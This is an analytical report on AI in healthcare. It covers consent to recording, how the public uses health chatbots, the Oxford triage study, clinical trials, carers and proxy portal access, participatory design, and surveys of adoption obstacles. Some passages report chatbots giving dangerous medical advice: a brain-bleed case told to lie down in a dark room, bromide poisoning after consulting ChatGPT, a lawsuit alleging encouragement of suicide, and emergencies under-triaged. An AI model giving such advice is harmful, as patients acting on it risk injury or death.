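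The record of consent can also be wrong. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without permission and that his medical notes contained a standard sentence saying he had agreed.

### Consent, notice or neither?

Asking for consent makes the most sense when AI is used to record a consultation. The conversation may cover an affair, a crime or a relative's illness, and patients who know they are being recorded can choose what to say. Refusing also does the patient no medical harm, because the doctor can type the note instead.

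But asking 20 patients a day for consent, at 30 seconds each, would take a doctor ten minutes, about as much time as the faster scribe in the Los Angeles trial saved. Patients may also agree out of politeness or because they fear annoying the doctor. Supporters of notice alone argue that it respects patients' wish to know without turning consent into a formality. Notice also gives patients a reason to check the note for mistakes.

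Others think that hospitals should often neither tell patients about AI nor ask for their consent. Nobody asks patients to approve the software that calculates their kidney function, and a ward cannot easily switch off a sepsis model for one patient. A notice could do harm if people trust good advice less because AI helped to write it. On this view, the hospital's duty is to make sure the software works, since patients cannot check that themselves.

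Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed in 2025 that what hospitals tell patients about an AI tool should depend on how much harm the tool could do and whether patients could do anything useful with the information. This seems right. It would justify asking for consent to recording and putting a notice on messages drafted by AI. For a sepsis model, a public list of the hospital's AI systems would probably be enough.

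### How many people ask chatbots about their health

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of the Americans Pew surveyed use chatbots for at least one health reason, such as finding the cause of symptoms (25%), understanding laboratory results (20%) or deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had done so in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider. Roughly 12% of all adults therefore asked a chatbot about their physical health and did not see a provider afterwards.

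Some people who ask a chatbot for health advice would otherwise get none. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using AI, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. In a survey by Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits, 21% of recent users said they turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored.

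In early 2026 several companies launched products for health questions, including ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI, which they pitch as tools to interpret test results, explain diagnoses and prepare patients for appointments (Medical Economics, 2026). American users can connect medical records and fitness app data to ChatGPT Health, so the model can take into account, for example, a creatinine result that has been rising for a year. Records can fill in facts a patient would forget to mention, but they don't show how the patient feels today.

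KFF found that 41% of users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results, to AI tools, even though 77% of the public worried about the privacy of such data. HIPAA generally does not cover records that patients give to a consumer chatbot, so their privacy depends more on the company's promises.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether chatbots help the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

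In late 2024, 1,298 British adults imagined themselves in these scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

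| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did so a little under half the time, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of responses were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

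Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. The loss from model to participant was larger, because participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were right, and participants were poor at telling which.

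The models also gave some bad answers. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. Another conversation included the Australian emergency number and part of an American phone number.

The usual tests would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. When another language model acted as the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

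The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25 to pretend to be. A real patient can notice new symptoms and answer questions about them, but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence of how conversations fail than of how often they fail today.

### Do stronger models do better?

Few comparable studies have tested newer models with real people. The largest appears to be a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants (Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*). They answered questions about diagnosis and urgency, then answered again after using a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

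Most newer studies give written cases directly to a model, so they test its advice but not the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT Health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. OpenAI replied that it designed the chatbot for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, not to give a single response, according to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026). That is a fair objection to a test that allows a single reply, but the Oxford participants did badly even though they could talk to the models for as long as they liked.

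In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 missed none of the 28 most urgent psychiatric cases. But overall accuracy was only 42.0% for GPT-4o and 45.5% for GPT-5, mainly because both overestimated the urgency of less serious cases.

Bean and colleagues argued that models would have to become more consistent before the public could rely on them, but consistency alone may not be enough. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) used settings that made a model's answers to Japanese cases more repeatable, but the model still understated the urgency of dangerous symptoms.

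### Why medical knowledge is not enough

Suppose patients mention the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time once it knows the symptom, and patients follow that advice 70% of the time. The chatbot then leads to the right action in 40% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7). Perfect medical knowledge would raise this only to 42%. Asking better questions, so that 90% of patients mentioned the symptom, would raise it to 60%.

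Doctors learn to ask about things patients don't know are important. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) argues that chatbots need the same skill. Older symptom checkers avoid part of the problem by asking a structured set of questions. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, one such product was right in 91% of written cases based on real patients whose urgency had originally been misjudged. Because the test used written cases, it doesn't show how well patients would answer the questions.

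The wording of an answer also matters. In one *CARE-Bench* example, a chatbot needed one more detail before it could advise a dizzy user. It asked for that detail only at the end of a long reply, after several other pieces of medical information, where a dizzy person could easily miss the question.

Chatbots also advise people on when to go to hospital, and their advice can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their symptoms, of whom 20 have an emergency and 700 could safely stay at home. At the error rates found for ChatGPT Health, about 10 of the emergencies would get advice that was not urgent enough, and about 450 people would seek care they didn't need. Real users' symptoms differ from test cases, so the true numbers could be much lower. Making the chatbot more cautious to catch the missed emergencies would probably also lead more people to seek unnecessary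 care.

### Trials of AI that talks to patients

Systems built for a particular medical task have produced better results than general chatbots. Google researchers trained a model called AMIE to take a patient's history, and compared it with 20 family doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. The results, published in 2025, showed that AMIE diagnosed the 159 cases more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the actors had scripts, and doctors rarely see patients by text chat. By March 2026, real patients at a primary care clinic had used such a system in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). A feasibility study mainly tests whether a clinic can use the system safely, not whether its patients recover better.

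In a Chinese trial published in 2026, 2,069 patients either spoke to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. PreA took their history and sent the specialist a summary. Specialist consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA, compared with 4.4 when they had not, and both patients and doctors rated communication more highly with PreA. The trial did not show whether patients became healthier.

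Two smaller trials did measure patients' health:

- In 2023 Ashwin Nayak and colleagues gave 16 people with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that asked about their blood sugar and adjusted their insulin according to a doctor's instructions. After eight weeks, 81% had their blood sugar under control, against 25% of 16 people who had usual care.
- In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% after four weeks, significantly more than among people on a waiting list.

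The diabetes trial was tiny and its assistant followed fixed rules, so the trial offers little evidence about generative AI. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, and people on the list knew they were getting no treatment. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in. General chatbots lack this supervision, and the FDA has yet to authorise any generative AI device.

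### Who benefits less

People with more education and money use health chatbots more. In the Pew survey, 44% of college graduates used them, compared with 23% of people with no education beyond high school. Among upper-income people, 48% used them, compared with 28% of lower-income people. Only 17% of people over 65 did, though older people have more illness to ask about. However, Healthcare Dive reports that people without health insurance use AI for health information more often than insured people do, even after adjustment for age and income. Uninsured people may be less able to get a doctor to check the answer.

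People who write less fluently may get worse advice from AI. In a 2025 study, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT changed patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, uncertain phrases or informal language. Four language models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem at home. The effect might be greatest for people with limited English or poor health literacy.

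Differences in speech are another source of inequality. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The longer pauses in the speech of people with aphasia seemed to contribute. An AI scribe with the same weakness would make more errors in the notes of these patients, who may find it hardest to correct them.

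AI could also help these patients. In 2024, Jonah Zaretsky and colleagues at NYU Langone used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 hospital discharge summaries, which lowered the reading level from US eleventh grade to sixth grade. But 18 of 100 reviews by doctors raised safety concerns, mostly because the new version left something out. In a study of children's discharge instructions, AI translations into Spanish and Portuguese were about as good as professional ones, but those into Haitian Creole were worse. AI translation may therefore be least reliable for the patients who have the fewest human interpreters.

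Surveys can miss some of the patients most likely to fare badly. Pew found that 56% of Asian Americans use health chatbots, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group it reports, but its figures for Asian Americans represent only those who speak English.

### Harms and benefits of general chatbots

The clearest accounts of harm are individual cases. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell exactly what it contained.

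Lawsuits make more serious allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate does not show whether talking to ChatGPT made their situation better or worse.

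Studies of accuracy don't establish how patients fare either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which experts and lay people both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to be correct. The review points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment.

The evidence of benefit is mostly users' own opinion. In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the health information very or extremely helpful and 5% said it wasn't helpful. But people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and those harmed most by bad advice may be unable to answer a survey. There are also individual successes, such as an American mother who used ChatGPT in 2023 to identify the spinal condition behind her son's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to find the cause.

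General chatbots have helped some patients and probably harmed others, but nobody knows whether they have done more good than harm. Newspapers report dramatic cases of both kinds but rarely minor ones, such as a patient who understood a blood test with a chatbot's help or waited two days too long to see a doctor after consulting one. A convincing trial would offer a chatbot to a random half of a large group of patients and compare the two halves' health and use of care over the following year. It would be hard to run now, because many people in the other half would use a chatbot anyway.

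## Where do families and carers fit, and does involving users improve design?

Developers usually design medical AI for one clinician and one patient, but families are often involved in much of the care. A mother may notice that her baby has stopped feeding, or a husband may remember which drug gave his wife a rash ten years ago. Relatives also fill pillboxes, interpret for people who speak little English, and make decisions for young children. When an adult lacks capacity (the ability to understand and make a particular decision), American law often lets relatives consent to treatment. In England, clinicians usually decide after consulting the family, unless the patient has formally appointed someone to decide.

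Little of what relatives notice reaches the medical record. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* (2026) examined the notes of 12 hospital patients whose condition had worsened sharply, and found a relative's concern recorded in only one set. An AI model trained on such notes cannot learn from what the relatives saw.

### A sick child

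At a Melbourne health service, staff asked parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" each time they took a child's vital signs. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for more than 24,000 children. Fewer than 5% of parents were worried, but 6.9% of those parents' children went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. Parents' worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. In about 19% of cases, the worry came before the first abnormal reading, typically by more than seven hours.

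Staff knew the parents' answers, which may have made them more likely to send a child to intensive care. Relying on parents' worry would also miss many of the children who need intensive care. If 50 of 1,000 parents are worried, the study's rates imply that about three of their children will need intensive care, along with 17 children whose parents were not worried. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (2026), a study of 2,375 children in an emergency department, built a score from parents' answers to three questions. The score predicted hospital admission with an AUC of only 0.64.

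An AI warning system for children should therefore use parents' worry alongside the vital signs. It would need to check repeatedly whether parents are worried, record the time of each answer, and let a worried parent trigger a review even when the model's score is low. Otherwise staff could dismiss a parent's justified worry because the score is reassuring.

English hospitals have a similar rule that doesn't involve AI. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents' concerns went unheeded. Martha's Rule now lets patients, families and staff ask a different team for an urgent review. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls in 19 months, 72% of them from families. About a third of all calls concerned a deteriorating patient, and 19% of all calls led staff to change the patient's treatment or transfer them. That is similar to the yield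 of the better sepsis alerts, though the two figures measure different things.

In 81% of the deterioration calls where an earlier warning score was on record, the score would not have triggered a review. Staff still changed the treatment or moved the patient in about 69% of those cases. These figures include calls by staff, and NHS England cautions against using them to compare ways of detecting deterioration, but they suggest that families and colleagues notice things the score leaves out.

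### An adult in intensive care

Intensive care patients often cannot communicate because of sedation, a breathing tube or the illness itself, so relatives speak for them (*Digital Tools for Information, Communication, Support, and Family Engagement*, 2026). An AI system that helped with these conversations would have to ask what the patient would have wanted, which may differ from what the relative wants, and know which relatives may receive information and who has the authority to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on the Communication and Support Processes* (2026), based on interviews with 23 relatives, recommends revisiting the plan repeatedly during a long illness, so a single explanation would not be enough, even if it were well written.

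Predictions of death need particular care because families act on them. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 20% chance of survival with continued treatment, but half the families agree to stop it, so only about ten patients survive. A model trained on those records would predict a 10% chance of survival for similar patients, and that lower estimate could lead more families to stop treatment.

The evidence on AI for these families is thin. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) found that AI drafts revised by doctors got better ratings, but it used invented end-of-life scenarios at one centre. *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated raters to compare a chatbot's answers with clinicians' on 30 typical questions from families. Neither study can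 show whether real relatives understand more or regret their decisions less.

### A person with dementia at home

A person with dementia may have several carers, and their number and roles change as the disease progresses. *Identification of Patient Portal Messages Sent From Non–Proxy Account Care Partners* (Portz, Martin and colleagues, 2024) covered 789 people with dementia in Colorado. The records listed an average of 2.1 carers per person, and carers had sent messages on behalf of 57% of the patients.

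An AI system used by a patient and his family would have to record who said what. If a man says he has taken his tablets and his wife says he hasn't, the doctor needs to see both statements. The system should address instructions to whoever will carry them out, and ask the patient, while he can still decide, what each relative may see. It should also detect when a carer is no longer coping, without recording her exhaustion as one of the patient's symptoms.

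### Proxy access and shared passwords

Hospitals can already tell carers and patients apart online through proxy access to a patient portal, a website or app where patients read their records and message staff. The patient names a carer, the hospital approves the request, and the carer gets a separate login. The hospital decides what that login allows. Proxy access does not by itself give the carer legal power to make medical decisions.

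*Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* (Salmi, 2024) cites a federal figure that 86% of American hospitals offer proxy access to patient portals. There may be no newer official figure. *Growth of Health IT-Enabled Patient Engagement Capabilities Among U.S. Hospitals* (Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99% of hospitals let patients view their records online in 2024, but proxy access is not among the nine functions it tracks. In practice, proxy access can be hard to find. When researchers led by Celine Latulipe phoned 102 hospitals posing as an older patient's daughter, 69 hospitals said they offered it, 26 said they didn't, and staff at seven did not know, according to The Rheumatologist.

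The share of carers who had opened the online record of the person they look after rose from 24% in 2020 to 51% in 2024, according to the US health department's technology office (ASTP's *Individuals access and use patient portals and smartphone health apps 2024*). But many log in as the patient. *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals* (Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues, 2025) found that of 91 carers who answered a survey, 48 used the patient's login and another 12 sometimes did. Only about 10% of the study's 16,005 older patients had a registered carer.

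Registering for a proxy account can be much harder than sharing a password. Salmi includes the story of a patient who had two weeks to prepare for brain surgery. Her hospital, two hours away, required an ink signature before giving her husband access. She spent hours on calls and emails, then gave up and redirected her portal alerts to his email address. Staff at 42 of 94 hospitals endorsed password sharing to Latulipe's callers. Only 13 of the 69 hospitals that offered proxy accounts let patients restrict what the carer could see.

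### When software takes the carer for the patient

Sharing passwords is riskier once AI answers from the patient's record, as Epic's portal chatbot does (TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*). For example, a woman who takes a blood thinner might log in as her mother, who doesn't, and ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her own headache. The chatbot might check the mother's drugs and say yes, even though taking ibuprofen with the daughter's blood thinner could cause serious bleeding.

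The chatbot could also reveal something the mother had told her doctor in confidence. In *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care* (2020), clinicians said they speak to patients and carers separately and look for signs of abuse, and they feared losing these checks online.

Software can try to identify who wrote a portal message. Gleason and DeGennaro (2025) tested ChatGPT on 1,973 messages in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Portal Messaging for Dementia Care* and got an AUC of 0.92 for detecting authors other than the patient. But most messages come from patients, so many flags would be false, as with sepsis alerts. If carers wrote 70 of 1,000 messages, and the software flagged 80% of theirs and 10% of the patients', it would flag 56 messages correctly and 93 wrongly.

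It would be simpler to ask people to identify themselves after logging in. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (2018) considers this option and acknowledges that it might seem to condone password sharing. It suggests that the portal then invite the patient to set up a proxy account for the carer.

### When patients and families disagree

American teenagers can consent to certain kinds of care themselves and have some right to keep that care private from their parents. Patient portals therefore give parents a more limited account, but many parents use the teenager's account. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (2021) examined 3,429 accounts at three institutions and found that guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a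 Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, warn that such access could make teenagers less willing to seek care. An AI summary could make the problem worse by moving a contraceptive prescription from an old note to the top of the screen.

*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (2025) proposes that AI consent systems withhold details from parents at the patient's request if the patient is over 16 or "Gillick-competent", a British legal term for a younger child who understands enough to consent. Clinicians would still see everything. Parents also have a legitimate interest in the information, since a 14-year-old with diabetes may need help with insulin. Hiding only particular items would serve such a family better than hiding everything from the parents.

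A son may want motion sensors in his elderly mother's flat because she sometimes goes out at night. She may find them humiliating. If she has the capacity to decide and refuses them, they should not be installed, even if he is paying. If she lacks that capacity, the family should still choose the least intrusive system that would keep her safe, such as one that reports an open front door at 3 a.m. but keeps no log of her visits to the bathroom.

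### What carers think of AI, and what it has done for them

In a British survey of 146 parents and carers that closed in 2023 (*Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 2025), 64% expected AI to read children's bone and joint X-rays more accurately than professionals. Yet 66% strongly preferred human supervision, and 71% wanted staff to ask permission before using AI. Other surveys are also small. Huang, Zeng and colleagues questioned 200 relatives at one Chinese hospital (*Parents’ understanding and attitudes toward the application of AI in pediatric healthcare*, 2025), and Akoglu and Simsek recruited 71 Turkish parents through messaging apps (*Parents’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Supported Pediatric Healthcare Services*, 2026). Gleason and DeGennaro interviewed only 13 dementia patients and carers, who accepted AI-drafted replies if a clinician checked each one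 and the clinic was open about using AI.

*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and robots for people with dementia or their carers. Only eight were randomised trials, and most of the others had fewer than 30 participants. The strongest result for carers came from *A Parallel-Group Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial* (Cheng, 2026), which assigned 274 participants in 43 countries to an online course or a one-month waiting list. The course reduced depression by 0.37 standard deviations and the burden of caring by 0.34. The average participant who took the course was less depressed than about 64% of those still waiting.

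That is a worthwhile gain, but it is weak evidence for AI. The programme was an automated course, which Chan and colleagues count as conversational AI. As in the Therabot trial, the comparison group knew they were on a waiting list, which may exaggerate the benefit. The comparison ran for a month, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts longer than that.

The evidence on generative chatbots comes mainly from interviews and small pilots. In *The PDC30 Chatbot*, Cheng and Ng (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4o and tested whether carers found it acceptable. *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs* (2026) describes interviews with 16 carers who had tried a different chatbot. These studies can improve a chatbot's design, but they cannot show that it helps carers or patients.

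### Who takes part in design, and with what power

In participatory design, the people who will use or live with a product help to shape it. They might be patients, carers, nurses or receptionists. What they can change depends on when they join. Suppose a company plans a night-time alarm for people with dementia. If carers join at the start, they may say that they already wake at every noise and would prefer someone to relieve them twice a week. Once the company has built the alarm, they can only suggest changes to it, such as making it quieter.

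The formal power of public contributors also matters. In the trial described in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026), three advisers with experience as patients or carers helped remove technical and promotional wording from the materials. Public contributors had no authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis, and the researchers describe their role as consultative.

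Participation can go further and change a project's focus or design. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) cites a project on severe mental illness that switched its focus to explainable AI after patients became involved. It also cites the redesign of the American formula for allocating donated kidneys, which is not AI but raises the same questions. An early proposal favoured the young because it relied heavily on how many years of life each patient would gain. After years of public debate, the version adopted in 2014 used expected survival mainly to match the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of patients likely to live longest.

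Such influence seems unusual. Syversen, Umney and colleagues (2025), in *How can we involve Patients?*, write that patients and the public are still not widely involved in research on medical AI, and *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (2025) says that developers often design tools in isolation from patients. Both are general judgements rather than counts. Frontline staff also seem to have little involvement, as the review of 93 nursing studies found that developers had largely left nurses out.

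Leaving a group out can hide problems that only its members see. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026) asked 37 Australians to name the biggest barrier to AI in eye care. The table shows how many people in each group named each of four barriers.

| Barrier | Clinicians (12) | Developers (7) | Health leaders (10) | Patients (8) |
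|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lack of evidence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on AI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Patients' need for human empathy and oversight | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The groups were tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, half of the patients raised a concern that no developer mentioned.

### Does participation improve the result?

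Involving users in design does not guarantee that people will use the result. Gleason and colleagues worked with patients, clinicians and staff to design a year-long campaign for proxy access to the patient portal, with brochures, posters and reminders at appointments. In the six months before the campaign, 0.7% of patients without a registered carer gained one, compared with 0.6% in the six months after. Registered carers did use the portal more, but the study had no comparison group, so the campaign may not have been the reason. Only 7% of survey respondents remembered receiving written materials. The campaign also left much of the awkward registration process in place.

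The best comparison comes from outside AI. In 2018 Joanna Crocker and colleagues pooled studies of patient involvement in clinical trials and found that it raised the odds of people enrolling by about 16%, though its effect on whether they stayed was unclear. A fair test for medical AI would give some clinics a tool designed with carers and others a version designed without them, then compare use, errors and patients' health. Penda's redesign of its alerts in Nairobi suggests that involving users may help, because clinicians' complaints led to specific changes. But Penda was coaching the clinicians at the same time, so any improvement may not be due to the redesign alone.

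One objection to participatory design is cost. Paying ten carers £25 an hour for six two-hour meetings comes to £3,000, and organising the meetings may cost more. Even so, this is little compared with the cost of installing a product that people avoid. Delay may cost a small company more than the meetings do. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, add that the complexity of AI and big data creates particular difficulties for public involvement. But carers can tell designers who will be awake when the alarm goes off, even if they don't understand neural networks.

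Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. People with a free afternoon and good English are the easiest to recruit, while someone caring for a parent around the clock may not be able to come. Developers can pay for replacement care, meet people at home or by phone, and use interpreters. The Tower Hamlets project used art to involve people with several long-term illnesses in a deprived part of London. Even a varied panel of ten cannot represent everyone, so developers still have to test the product on a much larger group.

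The most serious objection is that organisations often consult people after making the important decisions, then cite the consultation as approval. *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement* (2025) recommends involving people while researchers are still writing the grant application, when the research question can still change. Companies could similarly ask carers before choosing what to build, and publish what the carers asked for and which requests the company refused.

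## What do health systems name as the main obstacle, and does their behaviour agree?

Six recent surveys of health systems, clinicians and governments gave five different answers about the main obstacle to AI. Executives at US health systems mostly blamed immature products (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 2025). Leaders surveyed for McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* put integration first, as did surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland (Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, 2026). Healthcare staff blamed their leaders' ignorance of AI (Abedin, Hahn and colleagues, *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, 2026). Privacy and budgets tied for first place in a survey by HIMSS, a health IT association, used in Guidehouse's *2026 Healthcare AI Trends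 Report* (2026). European governments worried most about legal uncertainty, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe*, a presentation by Novillo Ortiz of the World Health Organization's European office (WHO/Europe).

| Survey | When | Who answered | How they answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poon and colleagues | September to October 2024 | 43 non-profit US health systems | Ranked six obstacles (share placing each in the top two) | Immature tools 77%, finance 47%, regulatory uncertainty 40%, low use by clinicians 17% |
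| Abedin and colleagues | September 2024 to January 2025 | 148 health professionals, 78% of them in Germany | Chose any number of obstacles at their own institution | Leaders' lack of knowledge 63%, integration 57%, infrastructure 52% |
| Novillo Ortiz | June 2024 to March 2025 | 50 governments | Rated 12 obstacles (share calling each major or moderate) | Legal uncertainty 86%, finance 78%, capacity 78%, data quality 76% |
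| Lünse and colleagues | June to September 2025 | 323 surgeons at university hospitals | Chose any number | Integration 77%, legal and data protection uncertainty 66%, lack of validated products 59% |
| Guidehouse | Summer 2025 | 50 leaders of US hospitals and health systems | Named obstacles to automating repetitive tasks | Privacy and security 48%, budget 48%, data quality 42%, lack of expertise or leadership 36% |
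| McKinsey | September to December 2025 | US leaders at care organisations, insurers and technology firms | Named obstacles to expanding generative AI | Integration 59%, risk and safety 43%, lack of skills third |

The 59% comes from AONL's *Workflow disruption biggest barrier to AI adoption, survey finds* (2026), a summary for nurse leaders that calls workflow disruption respondents' "top concern". But 59% and 43% add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one obstacle. The previous survey round, McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* (2025), had 150 respondents.

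All of these answers predate 2026. Qventus has a newer survey, but the company competes with the EHR vendors that its respondents complained about.

### Why the answers differ

Poon and colleagues asked respondents to choose from six obstacles, and access to data was not one of them. Poor access to data could still have influenced the result, because a developer with too few records to train on may produce an immature product. "Immature" could also mean inaccurate, unproven or hard to connect to the EHR, so the 77% may combine several complaints that other surveys list separately.

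Splitting one obstacle into several survey options can change which obstacle ranks first. Suppose 60 of 100 executives think the main problem is the product and 40 think it is money. If the survey has one option for each, the product ranks first by 60 votes to 40. If it instead splits the product into inaccuracy, lack of evidence and poor integration, and each gets 20 votes, money ranks first with 40.

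The surveys also counted answers differently. Poon's respondents, who were American executives, each chose a top two, so the shares for all six obstacles add up to about 200%. The surgeons could choose as many obstacles as they liked, and the shares for their top three alone add up to 202%. So although 66% of surgeons chose legal uncertainty and only 40% of executives put regulation in their top two, this does not show that the surgeons worried more about the law.

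WHO/Europe's press release *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports that 86% of countries call legal uncertainty "the primary barrier". But that figure combines the 24 governments, out of 50, that rated it a major obstacle with the 19 that rated it a moderate one, and governments could give the same rating to all 12 obstacles. If only major ratings count, legal uncertainty led finance by one country, 24 to 23. Among the 27 EU members, finance came first, according to ICT&health's *WHO*.

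People are also more likely to name problems that somebody else caused. Only 7% of Poon's respondents, who were mostly senior information executives, put a lack of support from leaders among their top two obstacles. In the mostly German survey, 63% of staff blamed their leaders' lack of knowledge. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but executives are unlikely to name themselves as an obstacle. Among the surgeons, heads of department named cost more often than trainees did, presumably because they see the bills.

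Developers see the main obstacle differently from buyers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed European companies and business associations for *AI in healthcare*, which begins its recommendations with access to health data. A hospital that buys a finished product doesn't have to obtain the records that the developer struggled to get.

Some people name obstacles they have only heard about. Among Abedin's respondents, 64% named regulation as an obstacle for healthcare in general, but only 50% named it for their own institution. Integration fell less, from 64% to 57%. Wutz, Söling and Köberlein-Neu (2026) interviewed 16 German doctors about medical chatbots in *Physicians’ expectations of the use of conversational agents in healthcare*. The doctors expected trouble with the law, privacy and interoperability, but only one of them had used such a chatbot in practice.

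Most survey respondents have already adopted AI. All 43 health systems in Poon's survey were at least developing or piloting an ambient scribe. Fewer than one in ten of the surgeons invited to another survey replied, and only 6.5% of those who did had never used AI. Only one of the 43 systems had annual revenue below $1 billion, compared with 26% of all US health systems. The surveys therefore leave out most of the hospitals that could not afford AI, as well as the companies that gave up because they lacked records. Organisations that have already bought a product will naturally complain more about installing it. McKinsey likewise suggests, based on its own results, that the main difficulty shifts from risk to integration once organisations move beyond planning.

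Health systems may rank their obstacles honestly and still miss the binding one, meaning the one whose removal would most increase use or benefit. Suppose a hospital always manages to connect new software, after six difficult months, but rejects nine out of ten products on price within a day. Its IT staff will remember the six months, although cheaper products would increase use far more than easier installation.

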